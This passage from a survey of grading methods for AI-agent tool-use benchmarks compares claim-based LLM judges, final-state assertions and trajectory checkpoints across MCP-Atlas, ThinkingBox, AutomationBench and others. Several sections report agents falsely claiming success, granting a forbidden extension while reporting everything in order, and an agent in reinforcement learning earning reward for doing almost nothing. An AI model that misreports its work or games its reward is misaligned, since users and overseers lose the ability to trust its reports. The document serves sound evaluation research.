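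Several newer graders relax the comparison of values:

- *ToolLIFT* (2026) describes a program that checks each call first and sends only mismatched values to a language model. This handles differences in date format, but it reintroduces a model's judgment.
- *UniToolCall* (2026) standardizes the calls, then accepts a remaining difference if a measure of similarity in meaning reaches 0.7. Such a threshold might also accept November 11 in place of November 1.
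- *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) compares values only for arguments that the builders select. The others must have the right type but can contain a wrong value.

None of these changes would help the agent that found Mara's order with `orders_by_email`. ToolLIFT's procedure immediately fails any agent that doesn't call a required tool, without sending the case to the language model.

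Strict sequence matching also penalizes agents that recover from mistakes. An agent that got an error, fixed the argument and tried again would fail because of the extra call. *M^3-Bench* (2025) reports that later calls in real MCP runs can correct earlier errors, so its grader compares calls to the same tool wherever they occur in the run.

Guo and colleagues did not store sequences of calls for MCP-AgentBench, because many tasks have several valid solutions. Matching answer text was also impractical because their reference answers are mostly 2,000 to 4,000 characters long. They instead used an LLM judge, which agreed with the majority of three experts on 55 of 60 answers from one model.

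MCP-AgentBench also claims that BFCL underrates some models that do well in practice. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed 53.0% of the MCP-AgentBench tasks using its built-in tool calling, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4o. But the paper gives no BFCL scores for comparison and calculates no correlation between the rankings on the two benchmarks.

Even if the rankings diverge, exact matching may not be the cause, because the two benchmarks also have different tasks and tools. Scores also depend on how a model makes its calls. Qwen3-235B-A22B passed 64.7% of the MCP-AgentBench tasks when it wrote its reasoning and calls as ordinary text, but 40.2% with built-in tool calling. That difference is larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. To isolate the effect of the grader, researchers would have to score the same recorded runs with both methods.

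## Checking claims in the final answer

Exact matching works poorly when a correct answer is a paragraph or longer, because agents will word it differently. A grader can instead check whether the answer contains the right facts, called claims. MCP-Atlas stores 1 to 23 claims per task, with an average of 4.7.

### How MCP-Atlas scores an answer

Bandi and colleagues grade each run in four steps:

1. Before any agent attempts the task, experts split the correct answer into claims. Software suggests some of the claims, and people review them.
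2. An LLM judge compares the agent's final answer with one claim at a time. It gives 1 if the answer covers the claim fully and accurately, 0.5 if it covers only some of the key details, and 0 if it covers none.
3. A program averages these scores. The average is called the coverage.
4. The run passes if its coverage is at least 0.75.

For a task with *n* claims that score *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the rule is:

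coverage = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n*, and the run passes if coverage ≥ 0.75

For example, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a coverage of 0.5, so the run fails.

The judge handles each claim in a separate call so that it doesn't lose track of a long list. Grading 20 models on all 1,000 tasks took about 94,000 calls. The judge isn't given the agent's tool calls, and the verdict doesn't depend on the reference solution, so an agent that finds the same facts in another way gets full credit. It is unclear whether the judge receives the user's request. Scale AI lists it among the judge's inputs, but the prompt that Bandi and colleagues publish contains only the claim and the answer.

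Under that prompt, the judge should accept numbers within 5% of the stored value and percentages within one percentage point, and should treat "0.5", "50%" and "half" as equivalent. This prevents many of the formatting and rounding failures of exact matching, but it can let real errors through. For a claim that a project has 40 open issues, an answer of 41 is within the tolerance, even though a count should be exact. Read literally, the rule would also allow 2019 in place of 2017. The prompt does require more precision where the meaning depends on it, so a capable judge would probably reject the wrong year.

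### Two runs on the Castleman task

Scale AI has published two graded runs on the task about Jane Castleman's paper and the company's advertising campaigns:

| Claim | GLM 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's year and title | 1 | 1 |
| The text of its abstract | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at an engagement rate of 15% | 0 | 1 |
| The three started on June 24, 2022, September 20, 2019 and September 9, 2017 | 0 | 1 |
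| Their localities are National, International and International | 0 | 1 |
| **Coverage** | **0.4** | **1.0** |
| **Verdict** | **Fail** | **Pass** |

GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in a knowledge graph that held data about a construction company. It told the user that it could find no campaign data. Because it never found the Notion database, its answer missed three claims.

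GPT-5 presented the campaign that started in 2017 as the answer. In a note at the end, it mentioned the tie and gave the dates and localities of the other two campaigns. The judge gave the answer full credit because it contained all the facts, even though it put one campaign first.

GPT-5 passed because of the note. Without it, GPT-5 would have scored 1 on each of the two claims about the paper and probably no more than 0.5 on each of the three about the campaigns. Its coverage would then have been at most 0.7, which is a fail, even though the request literally asked for only one campaign.

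An exact-match grader would probably have failed GPT-5. If the stored answer listed all three campaigns, the one GPT-5 gave as its answer would be incomplete. If it listed only one, the builder would have had to choose it arbitrarily, and an agent that picked another would fail. The builder could ask for all the tied campaigns in order of date, but this would reveal the tie.

Matching the agent's tool calls against those in the reference solution would be no better. The reference solution searches for the paper with the words "jane castleman ad locality 2024", but many other searches would find the same paper.

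### Why the number of claims matters

An agent passes a task if its coverage is at least 0.75, so it can lose up to a quarter of the available points. It can therefore miss one claim on a four-claim task, but missing one on a three-claim task lowers its coverage to 0.67, which fails.

The way the builder divides an answer into claims can therefore change the verdict. Suppose an answer meets two of three claims and fails. If the builder had split one of the claims it met into separate claims for a date and a place, the same answer would meet three of four and pass.

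The number of claims also determines how much harm the judge's mistakes do. Suppose an answer is perfect, but the judge wrongly gives 0 to 10% of true claims, and these errors are independent. With three claims, the judge must accept all of them, which happens with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. With four claims, the answer can survive one wrong rejection, so it passes with probability 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 95%. The same calculation for other numbers of claims gives:

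| Claims in the task | Largest loss that still passes | Chance that a perfect answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 90% |
| 2 | Half of one claim | 81% |
| 3 | Half of one claim | 73% |
| 4 | One claim | 95% |
| 5 | One claim | 92% |
| 7 | One and a half claims | 85% |
| 8 | Two claims | 96% |

The answer's chance of passing falls as the number of claims rises from four to seven, because the judge has more claims it could reject but the answer can still pass with at most one completely rejected.

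This is a simplified model. If the judge gave half credit instead of none, a perfect answer to a three-claim task would still pass despite one judging error. Judging errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misreads a date format may reject every claim with a date in it.

An error rate of about 10% is plausible for a model judge, though the best comparison comes from outside tool use. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a language model's judgments with those of human annotators on whether recorded answers satisfied 664 yes-or-no items, and the two agreed on 89.3% of the items. The disagreements include both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by the model, so the rate of wrong rejections alone is uncertain. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one might do better.

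### Changing the pass threshold

The threshold of 0.75 is a convention. Bandi and colleagues also calculated pass rates at 0.50 and 0.90 for all 20 models, including these four:

| Model | Mean coverage | Pass rate at 0.50 | Pass rate at 0.75 | Pass rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 0.862 | 89.6% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.785 | 87.2% | 70.6% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.769 | 82.4% | 69.8% | 53.9% |
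| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.517 | 55.8% | 40.2% | 27.1% |

The overall ranking changes little, with a rank correlation of 0.965 between the 0.50 and 0.75 thresholds (1 would mean an identical order). But two particular models can switch order. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by about five points at the loosest threshold, is nearly level with it at 0.75 and trails by five points at the strictest.

GPT-5.4 gives more answers that are at least half complete than Claude Opus 4.5 does, but fewer that are complete or nearly so. This is consistent with GPT-5.4 stopping early in 41% of its failures, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.5. The strict column is more relevant to someone who needs every figure in a report, because under the strict threshold a task with fewer than five claims requires full credit on all of them.

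An earlier version of the paper reported pass rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of 71.4% at the loosest threshold, 62.3% at the middle one and 53.8% at the strictest. These figures predate the April 2026 re-scoring.

The model's pass rate at 0.75 has risen since then, but its mean coverage has fallen from 78.5%, which Scale AI reported alongside the old pass rate, to 76.9%. This can happen because the pass rate depends only on how many answers reach the threshold. An answer that rises from 0.70 to 0.75 adds a pass, while one that falls from 0.60 to 0.30 leaves the pass rate unchanged. A reader who saw only the pass rate would think the answers had become more complete.

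### How far to trust the judge

The original paper also reported that its judge agreed with human raters 78% of the time. The newest version leaves this figure out and includes no new comparison with human raters. The old figure wouldn't apply to the current judge because Scale AI has changed the model.

Bandi and colleagues had three models each grade every run. The average pass rate across the 20 agents was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. Each agent's highest and lowest pass rates differed by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Most agents kept roughly the same rank, but Claude Opus 4.7 came second with the Gemini judge, third with the GPT judge and fifth with the Claude judge. Bandi and colleagues reasonably conclude that small differences near the top may reflect the choice of judge.

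The judges show little sign of favoring their own models. The Gemini judge gave its own model a pass rate 2.1 points above the average of the other two judges, but its pass rates for agents in general were 2.3 points higher.

This comparison can't replace a check against human judgment. It covers pass rates rather than individual claims, and two judges can pass the same number of runs but disagree about which runs should pass. All three judges also use the same claims, so any fault in a claim affects them all. Each would probably have failed the literal, one-campaign answer to the Castleman task. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that some claims depend on a particular reading of an ambiguous request, so even a perfect agent might not score 100%.

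### Judging the whole run at once

Some benchmarks use holistic judging, in which a judge makes an overall assessment instead of checking each fact separately. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for 95 everyday tasks, many of which depend on current information. The judge receives the request, the final answer, the tool descriptions, the history of tool calls and a list of key points that a successful run must cover, such as saving a report in the right folder. It then returns a single verdict of success or failure.

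Mo and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ones on runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They report 78.95% agreement in one place, apparently for both models, and 81.05% in another, apparently for Claude Sonnet 4 only.

The published success rates, agreement rates and F1 scores (which combine the two kinds of error) are enough to reconstruct the individual counts:

| | Judge passed the run | Judge failed the run |
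|---|---|---|
| People passed it | 116 | 14 |
| People failed it | 26 | 34 |

The judge passed 26 of the 60 runs that people considered failures. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with people on 130 of the 190 runs, or 68%, so this judge's 79% agreement is only 11 percentage points better. The agreement rate also does not show that the judge's errors, on balance, raised the scores of these two models.

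In 45% of the disagreements, the agent wrongly assumed that it had finished or had information that it lacked, and the judge accepted this. In one case, the judge passed a run because the agent had created the required file, even though the agent had never obtained the information that belonged in it. Mo and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to miss in a long record.

When ten models judged the Claude Sonnet 4 runs by vote, the result agreed with people 77.89% of the time, slightly less often than the usual judge did alone. Voting cancels out random errors but not errors that most of the judges share.

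Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, ask for scores instead of a verdict. Their judge rates six qualities from 1 to 10:

- how much of the request the agent fulfilled
- how well tool results support the answer
- whether the agent chose suitable tools
- whether the arguments were correct
- whether the agent respected the dependencies between calls
- whether it avoided wasted calls and made independent ones in parallel

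The judge grades each run without a stored answer, using a summary of the run, a more detailed version of the request than the agent saw, and notes on how the tools depend on one another. It scores each run five times, with the qualities in a different order each time, and a program averages the results.

Three people then rated their agreement with the judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.43, up from 1.24 when the judge scored each run only once. People who see a score first may be inclined to accept it, so this is a weaker test than having people score the runs independently and comparing their scores with the judge's.

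The overall MCP-Bench score is also hard to interpret. The published numbers fit a simple average of four groups of scores: valid tool calls, task completion, tool use and planning. A program checks the first group, and nearly every model does well on it. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model tested, scores 0.428 overall but only 0.261 for fulfilling the request. More than half of its total comes from making valid calls, so a score of 0.428 doesn't mean that the agent completed 43% of the tasks or 43% of the work.

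The three methods compare like this:

| | MCP-Atlas | LiveMCPBench | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference material | Claims from the correct answer | Key points | Detailed request and notes on dependencies |
| What the judge sees of the run | Final answer | Final answer and tool calls | Final answer and a summary of the run |
| Judge calls per run | One per claim | One | Five |
| Result | Coverage, then pass or fail | Pass or fail | Average of several scores |
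| Reported agreement with people | 78% (older judge) | 79–81% | 1.43 out of 2 |

The agreement figures measure different things, so they don't show which judge is most accurate. Checking claims lets anyone see which fact made an agent fail and check that decision against the answer. But it requires a correct answer that stays the same, which rules out many LiveMCPBench tasks. Mo and colleagues propose a combined approach in which the judge would verify each key point separately and look for evidence in the raw tool results. This seems promising because it would keep the individual checks while also covering what the agent did.

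### What claim checks miss

Every claim counts equally, whatever its importance to the user. Suppose a benchmark graded Mara's refund with four claims: she is customer C-204, O-917 is her latest order, the order is lost, and the shop has refunded it. An agent that got the first three right and then reported that it couldn't issue refunds would score 0.75 and pass, but Mara wouldn't have her money back. The builder could fix this by requiring the refund claim for a pass. The way an answer is divided into claims can also accidentally give one part more weight. In the Castleman task, the campaigns count for 60% of the score only because the author divided that part of the answer into three claims.

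False statements often don't lower the score. According to Scale AI's documentation, claims define what must be present in a response. GPT-5 could have added an invented budget for each campaign and kept its full score, because no claim mentions budgets. The judge might detect a direct contradiction, such as two different start dates for one campaign, since the prompt requires a claim to be covered accurately. But an agent that can't determine which of two values is correct may still gain by giving both. The MCP-Bench judge is better able to detect unsupported statements, because it estimates what share of the answer's statements the tool results support.

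A judge that sees only the answer also can't tell where a fact came from. Castleman's paper is from 2024, so a newer model might have learned its title and abstract in training and get credit for two claims without searching. Bandi and colleagues report how often agents failed without calling a tool, but not how often they passed without calling one. LiveMCPBench instructs its judge to fail an agent that relies on its own knowledge. This rule makes sense for a test of tool use, though a user who only wanted the abstract wouldn't mind if the agent supplied it from memory.

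The most serious gap is that checking claims in the final answer doesn't verify the agent's actions. If an agent writes that it has refunded O-917, its answer satisfies the refund claim even if it never called `refund_order`. If it also refunded O-881 by mistake and didn't mention this, the judge would miss the error. This gap matters less in MCP-Atlas, whose claims are facts found with tools, but its judge would also miss any unwanted change the agent made.

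Showing the judge the tool calls helps, but it doesn't establish that the calls worked. Some LiveMCPBench tasks require the agent to create files, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check the final state of the environment. Their judge would accept a success message from a tool that, like the one in MedAgentBench, had changed nothing.

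## Assertions on the final state

A grader can check whether an agent refunded O-917 by reading the shop's database after the run instead of trusting the agent's message. A state assertion is an executable check that a condition holds, or does not hold, in the environment at that point.

### From two snapshots to a verdict

The grader compares the environment before and after the run to find every change the run made, wanted or unwanted. In Mara's case, the only change should be one new refund, for O-917. If the agent also issued store credit, the comparison shows a second new record.

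Li and colleagues, who built ThinkingBox, write this as a short calculation. A program extracts the side effects *e* from the starting state *s*₀, the final state *s*ₜ and the trajectory τ:

*e* = Δ(*s*₀, *s*ₜ, τ)

Each of *m* checks then returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

A single zero makes the product zero, so one failed check fails the run, however many others pass.

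The harness needs a way to read the data that doesn't depend on the agent. In ThinkingBox, every MCP server has three reserved tools that the agent never sees. According to Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, one loads the starting records, another returns the effects after the conversation ends, and the third shuts the server down.

### Assertions for a hotel booking

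In Microsoft's example, a guest asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and confirms the request but never records it, and the guest finds out at check-in. After a correct run, the booking lists the preference and the support ticket has the status "solved".

A small set of assertions for a task like this might be:

```python
old = before.bookings["B-310"]
new = after.bookings["B-310"]

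# Positive: the run must make these true
assert "quiet room" in new.special_requests
assert after.tickets["T-52"].status == "solved"

# Negative: the run must not change any of this
assert new.dates == old.dates
assert new.price == old.price
assert after.other_bookings == before.other_bookings
assert after.payments == before.payments
```

Five possible runs would give these results:

| What the agent does | Positive checks met | Negative checks met | Verdict |
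|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the request and closes the ticket | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Pass |
| Does the same after several unnecessary lookups | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Pass |
| Confirms the request but changes nothing | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Fail |
| Adds the request to another guest's booking as well | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | Fail |
| Makes the right changes but tells the guest that the hotel refused | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Pass |

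The fourth run fails only because of the negative checks. The last run still passes because the checks look at the final state, which doesn't include the guest's conversation.

### Origins in AppWorld and τ-bench

Li and colleagues build on two benchmarks from 2024. τ-bench grades the state of the database at the end of the conversation with the simulated customer. AppWorld gives coding agents nine simulated apps and tests the state of those apps afterwards. Its tests accept different solutions to the same task but also detect collateral changes, meaning changes to data unrelated to the task. Li and colleagues rate AppWorld's checks for side effects as full and τ-bench's as partial.

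Later benchmarks differ in how much of the final state they check. A builder can list particular facts to check, write a longer script for each task, or compare the entire database with a correct copy.

### AutomationBench and its lists of assertions

AutomationBench, by Shepard and Salimans, grades each task against a list of facts about the final state. Every task must require at least one change to stored data. If a task calls for judgment, such as how urgent a request is, the agent has to record its decision in a structured field, where a program can check it.

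The task with the €120,000 deal shows how the assertions work. The agent must mark the deal as won and notify the right teams, following a policy that it has to find in an inbox. Zapier lists six assertions:

| Assertion | Mistake it can detect |
|---|---|
| The Meridian Corp deal has the stage "Closed Won" | Updating a deal with a similar name instead |
| The executive team has an email with the deal's name, $156,000 and "Enterprise" | Using an old exchange rate or account tier |
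| The support escalation team has an email with the same details | Missing an urgent case on the parent company's account |
| The sales vice president has no win notice | Using the old account tier |
| The small-business team has no win notice | Using the tier of a similarly named account |
| The general sales team has no win notice | Falling back on an obvious default |

The last three are negative assertions. Without them, an agent could email every team in the company to make sure it reached the right ones, and still pass.

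All checks are exact string matches or structural comparisons, with no LLM judge. To test the harness, Shepard and Salimans wrote a separate set of simple tasks, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on them. That score makes a general fault in the grading unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the longer assertion lists of the hard tasks are correct.

When the benchmark appeared in April 2026, the highest score was 9.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. By early December, the best results in each business area were:

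| Area | Highest-scoring model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.0% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.0% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65.0% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59.0% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.0% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.3% |

Each row shows the best model at its best effort setting, so no ranked model can score above about 58% overall. Corrections to the tasks may explain some of the rise since April, but a rise this large probably reflects better models.

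### MCPMark and its verification scripts

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a program for each of its 127 tasks instead of a short list. The program inspects the environment after the agent stops. The tasks use the workspace application Notion, the code-hosting service GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. They start from 38 prepared states, such as a Notion template or a code repository with a realistic history.

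The scripts average 210 lines. Part of the reason is probably that real applications add IDs and timestamps that differ from run to run, so a script must pick out the data that matters. Wu and colleagues developed each one as follows:

1. A language model drafts the script from the task's instructions.
2. An expert completes the task with help from an agent.
3. The expert runs the script on the result and corrects it until it fits the instructions.
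4. The expert then alters the final state by hand, to see whether the script accepts successful outcomes and rejects unsuccessful ones.

The last step tests the grader directly, which many benchmarks don't do, but it covers only the outcomes that the expert thought of. Wu and colleagues also rechecked every task that no model had solved, since a faulty script can make a task impossible.

This work took three to five hours of expert time per task, or roughly 380 to 640 hours in total. GPT-5 had the highest success rate in the 2025 results, at 52.6%, but those results predate all of today's leading models.

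### ThinkingBox and the whole database

Li and colleagues compare the final database with a stored correct version, which they call the golden state. The program first compares hashes, short fingerprints that match when the underlying data match. If the hashes differ, it reports any wrong field values, missing records and extra records.

This approach works as a negative assertion on everything outside the expected change. An agent that opened an unnecessary second ticket would fail, even though nobody wrote a check for extra tickets. Under AutomationBench's method, the run would fail for that change only if a builder had listed it.

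The disadvantage is that each task can have only one correct final state. Li and colleagues therefore left out tasks with several defensible outcomes. If a hotel could reasonably offer an unhappy guest either a refund or a free night, the task could not be in ThinkingBox, although a grading script could accept either outcome. The comparison must also ignore or standardize text that agents phrase in their own way, or nearly every run would fail.

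For 477 of the 507 tasks, the database alone determines the verdict. The other 30 tasks add one or more yes-or-no questions about the agent's final response, which an LLM judge (GPT-5.4-mini) answers. Half of these 30 are hotel tasks, and half are internal IT support tasks at a bank. In the quiet-room task, for example, the judge checks that the agent told the guest that the preference depends on availability. In other tasks, it checks that the agent did not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. Li and colleagues added these questions only where the correct outcome includes something that no database field records.

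The verdict is still the product of its component scores, so a tactful answer can't make up for a wrong record. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate per run, at 66.5%.

### How ThinkingBox runs fail

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models into four types:

| Failure type | What happened | Average share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | A call or lookup failed and the agent did not recover | 79.9% |
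| Wrong state update | The agent's change went through, but the result was wrong | 10.3% |
| Incomplete resolution | The agent tried to act but ended with an incomplete or contradictory response | 7.0% |
| No state-changing action | The agent looked things up but never made the required change | 2.9% |

In one tool-usage failure, a bank employee with read-only access to an application asked for write access. The system rejected the agent's request because the employee already had an access entry. The agent should have removed the old entry, created the new one and recorded the change in a ticket. It did none of this but told him it had updated his access.

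An agent can make a wrong update without causing an error message. In another run, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210. The agent checked her history and found that she had already received two extensions in the past year, the maximum for her type of account. It granted a third, marked the ticket as solved and reported that everything was in order. Every call that changed data worked as designed, so only a check of the result could reveal the mistake.

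A third example is more debatable. A customer asked for an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and described its status accurately, and the customer thanked it. The run failed because the agent hadn't put the ticket on hold during the carrier's investigation, as company policy required. The agent had access to the policy, so the check is fair, but the customer would have noticed nothing wrong.

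The table probably understates wrong updates because each failed run gets only the first label that applies, and tool usage comes first. If the insurance agent had also failed to recover from an unsuccessful lookup, its run would have been labeled a tool-usage failure, even though it made the same forbidden extension.

In a separate analysis of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 43% of the runs left something extra in the final state. Unwanted changes are therefore common among failed runs, but the analysis doesn't show how many runs failed only because of them, since most also had wrong values.

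Li and colleagues then asked how many of these failures weaker graders would have passed:

| What the weaker grader requires | Failed runs it would pass |
|---|---|
| A final response with the completion marker and no question | 84.9% |
| The same, plus at least one call that changes data | 80.9% |
| The same, plus no explicit error in the last tool result | 67.2% |

A run can therefore look finished in several ways and still leave the wrong records. In the AutomationBench results from April, agents falsely declared success in 72% of failures with Claude Opus 4.7, 84% with GPT-5.4 and 91% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

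### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

AutomationBench, like ThinkingBox, gives a run credit only if every scored assertion passes. Shepard and Salimans argue that businesses don't want partially completed workflows. Their argument makes sense for the €120,000 deal, where notifying the wrong team could cause more trouble than notifying no one.

The drawback is that a run with one small mistake scores the same as a run that achieved nothing. Zapier therefore also calculates partial credit, the fraction of assertions met, for debugging and training, but leaves it out of the official score.

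Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, describes a compromise in *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). It ran the same 657 private tasks and divided their nearly 12,000 assertions into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which already hold at the start and which the agent must not break. The main score is the share of objectives met without any guardrail violation.

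An agent's score depends heavily on the measure used. On Artificial Analysis' current results page for *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon at its highest effort setting meets 94% of objectives and has a main score of 79.3%. Under Zapier's rule, its overall score can't exceed about 58%. Small error rates compound across objectives, as they do in chains of calls. An agent with an independent 94% chance of meeting each of ten objectives would meet all ten in about 54% of runs.

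The 94% gives a better idea of how much of the work the agent does, while the stricter score is a better guide to how often someone could leave the result unchecked. A company that reviews every result might save time with an agent that usually completes most of the task, but one that lets the agent email customers unsupervised needs the stricter score.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies faults in the assertions. The private tasks have about 18 assertions each, so if each assertion had an independent 1% chance of error, about 17% of perfect runs would fail. With partial credit, a perfect run would lose one percentage point on average.

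### Passing without doing anything

In the hotel example, an agent that changes nothing still meets four of the six assertions, because all the negative ones are true from the start. It would score 67% if the score were the share of assertions met. The same agent would meet three of the six assertions for the €120,000 deal.

This can distort training as well as scores. Zapier used AutomationBench for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns to do whatever earns a reward. Prime Intellect's *How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop* reports that during one training run, the agent's calls to the applications fell almost to zero while its reward stayed flat, so it was getting credit for doing almost nothing. Prime Intellect doesn't identify which part of the reward was at fault, but credit for negative assertions would produce this pattern.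 Zapier used the finding to correct the reward.

Counting violations alone has the same weakness. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b have the fewest guardrail violations on AutomationBench-AA, at 0.00 per task, probably because these small models change very little. Among the models that Artificial Analysis tested at launch in July, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 0.46, and the third-highest main score.

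Even all-or-nothing scoring can reward inaction if every assertion already holds before the run. Suppose a guest asks for a refund that the hotel's policy forbids. The correct outcome is no refund, so a grader might check only that the payments are unchanged. An agent that crashed immediately would then pass, just like one that read the policy and refused.

The builder can stop an agent from passing a refusal task by doing nothing if the task requires a record of the refusal, such as a ticket closed with the right reason. AutomationBench requires every task to change something for the same purpose, and ThinkingBox's reviewers confirm that the checks reject a run with no action. To test a finished benchmark for this problem, the builder can run an agent that does nothing and see whether it passes any tasks.

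### Mistakes that state checks allow or create

A list of assertions can't catch a change that nobody thought to check for. The company in the €120,000 task has three deals with similar names. If an agent marked all three as won and sent the correct emails, it would meet all six assertions that Zapier lists, but the sales records would overstate revenue. Comparing the whole database with the golden state would reveal this mistake, but it would miss anything stored elsewhere. It can also reject correct work if the golden state is wrong or a simulated tool is defective.

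State checks also don't cover what the agent tells the user, unless the builder adds a separate check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. For example, a guest might cancel a booking because the agent wrongly said that the hotel had refused a quiet room. AutomationBench does not check the agent's reply, but it does check messages that the agent sends through the simulated applications.

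Checking those messages brings back the problems of exact matching. In one AutomationBench task, the agent must create a fire-drill task in a project-management application and then notify a Slack channel. The grader checks the message for the text "Due: 2026-02-18". An agent that wrote "due February 18, 2026" would fail, although the published, simplified version of the task does not specify the wording the grader requires.

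A check for forbidden text can also fail an agent that did nothing wrong, because the text may appear when the agent explains why it left an item alone. This may be why Shepard and Salimans instruct agents to list only the items they acted on and not to mention any they skipped. The rule helps prevent grading errors, but a manager might well want to know which invoices an assistant had left out and why.

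Finally, reading data doesn't change the final state. If an agent is asked to compare three suppliers and recommend the cheapest, the database looks the same whether it did the research or guessed. A builder can ask the agent to save its recommendation in a spreadsheet so that the grader has something to check, but a correct entry still doesn't show that the agent looked at all three suppliers. The evidence for that is in the trajectory, which contains the agent's calls and their results.

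## Grading effects in the recorded run

A grader can check the trajectory for only the few things every good run must contain. For the supplier comparison, it could require a price from each of the three suppliers to appear in some tool result, regardless of which tools the agent used or in what order.

The trajectory also shows actions that leave no mark on the final state. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership. An agent can permit another account to transfer a token and later withdraw the permission. The final state looks unchanged, but the other account could have taken the token in between. A grader that checked only the final state missed 239 of 254 trajectories with this pattern, while one that checked the whole trajectory caught them all.

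### Milestones in ToolSandbox

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, used an early form of this method. In one of their tasks, a user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The run has four milestones:

1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches for the contact with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
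4. The message database then contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

An agent that tries to send the message first, gets an error and then turns the service on can still reach all four milestones. The grader scores each milestone from 0 to 1 for similarity and averages the scores, using the best match that respects the order.

Builders can also define minefields, which are events that must not happen and that reduce the score to zero if they do. For example, if a task needs the current time but no tool provides it, any call to the tool that calculates time differences is a minefield, because the agent must have invented one of the times. But an agent that rarely calls tools will avoid most minefields. Mistral 7B scored 76.8 on tasks with a missing tool but 29.8 overall, while GPT-4o scored 42.0 on those tasks and 73.0 overall.

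Researchers still use these milestones, sometimes with a low threshold for success. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), a run succeeds if it scores above 0.55. An agent that fully met three of the four milestones above would pass with 0.75, even if the missing one was the message itself.

### Checkpoints in DynamicMCPBench

Writing milestones by hand took Lu and colleagues many rounds of revision. For DynamicMCPBench, Kamiński and colleagues instead distill four kinds of requirement from successful runs:

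- **Effects:** the agent must successfully call one tool from a set of interchangeable tools, with arguments that meet any stated condition.
- **Values:** certain text must appear in a tool result or in the final message.
- **Forbidden actions:** the agent must not cause certain effects, such as deleting a file or changing the wrong record.
- **Order:** one effect must come before another, but only if the second depends on the first.

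The first two are the checkpoints. A run passes only if it meets every requirement, and no language model takes part in the scoring.

In practice, grades depend almost entirely on the checkpoints, because order requirements are rare in the collection and agents used a forbidden tool in only 75 of the 8,496 runs that offered one.

Kamiński and colleagues say their grader never grades the final answer, but a value checkpoint can come close to doing so. In the task that compares Apple, Microsoft and Google, the final message must contain the three company names and the terms "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet", so an agent that correctly wrote "Alphabet" instead of "Google" could fail.

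### One specification and two valid runs

Suppose the request about Mara's missing order also asks the agent to send her the shop's delivery policy. The menu now includes `orders_by_email` and two ways to send a document, `send_email` and `share_file`. A simplified specification might be:

The grader checks the recorded run against three checkpoints. The first is a value checkpoint, which requires a tool result showing order O-917 as lost. The second and third are effect checkpoints. The second requires a successful `refund_order` call with `order_id = "O-917"`. The third requires a successful call to either `send_email` or `share_file`, with `to = "mara@example.com"` and `file = "delivery-policy.pdf"`.

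Forbidden
  refund_order with any other order_id
  issue_store_credit

Order
  1 before 2
```

Two agents could meet it like this:

| Step | Run A | Meets | Run B | Meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer` returns C-204 | – | `share_file` sends Mara the policy | 3 |
| 2 | `list_orders` shows O-917 as lost | 1 | `orders_by_email` shows O-917 as lost | 1 |
| 3 | `refund_order` refunds O-917 | 2 | `refund_order` refunds O-917 | 2 |
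| 4 | `send_email` sends Mara the policy | 3 | `orders_by_email` confirms the refund | – |

Both runs pass, although they share only one call. Sending the policy doesn't depend on the refund, so it can come first or last. If run A were the stored solution, an exact-match grader would fail run B. If either agent had also refunded O-881, it would still have met all three checkpoints but failed because that refund is forbidden.

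### How often people agreed with the grader

To test the grader, annotators reviewed all 750 results of Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model that Kamiński and colleagues ran on their own hardware. Some results got more than one review, for a total of 975:

| | People passed it | People failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed it | 488 | 26 | 514 |
| Grader failed it | 230 | 231 | 461 |
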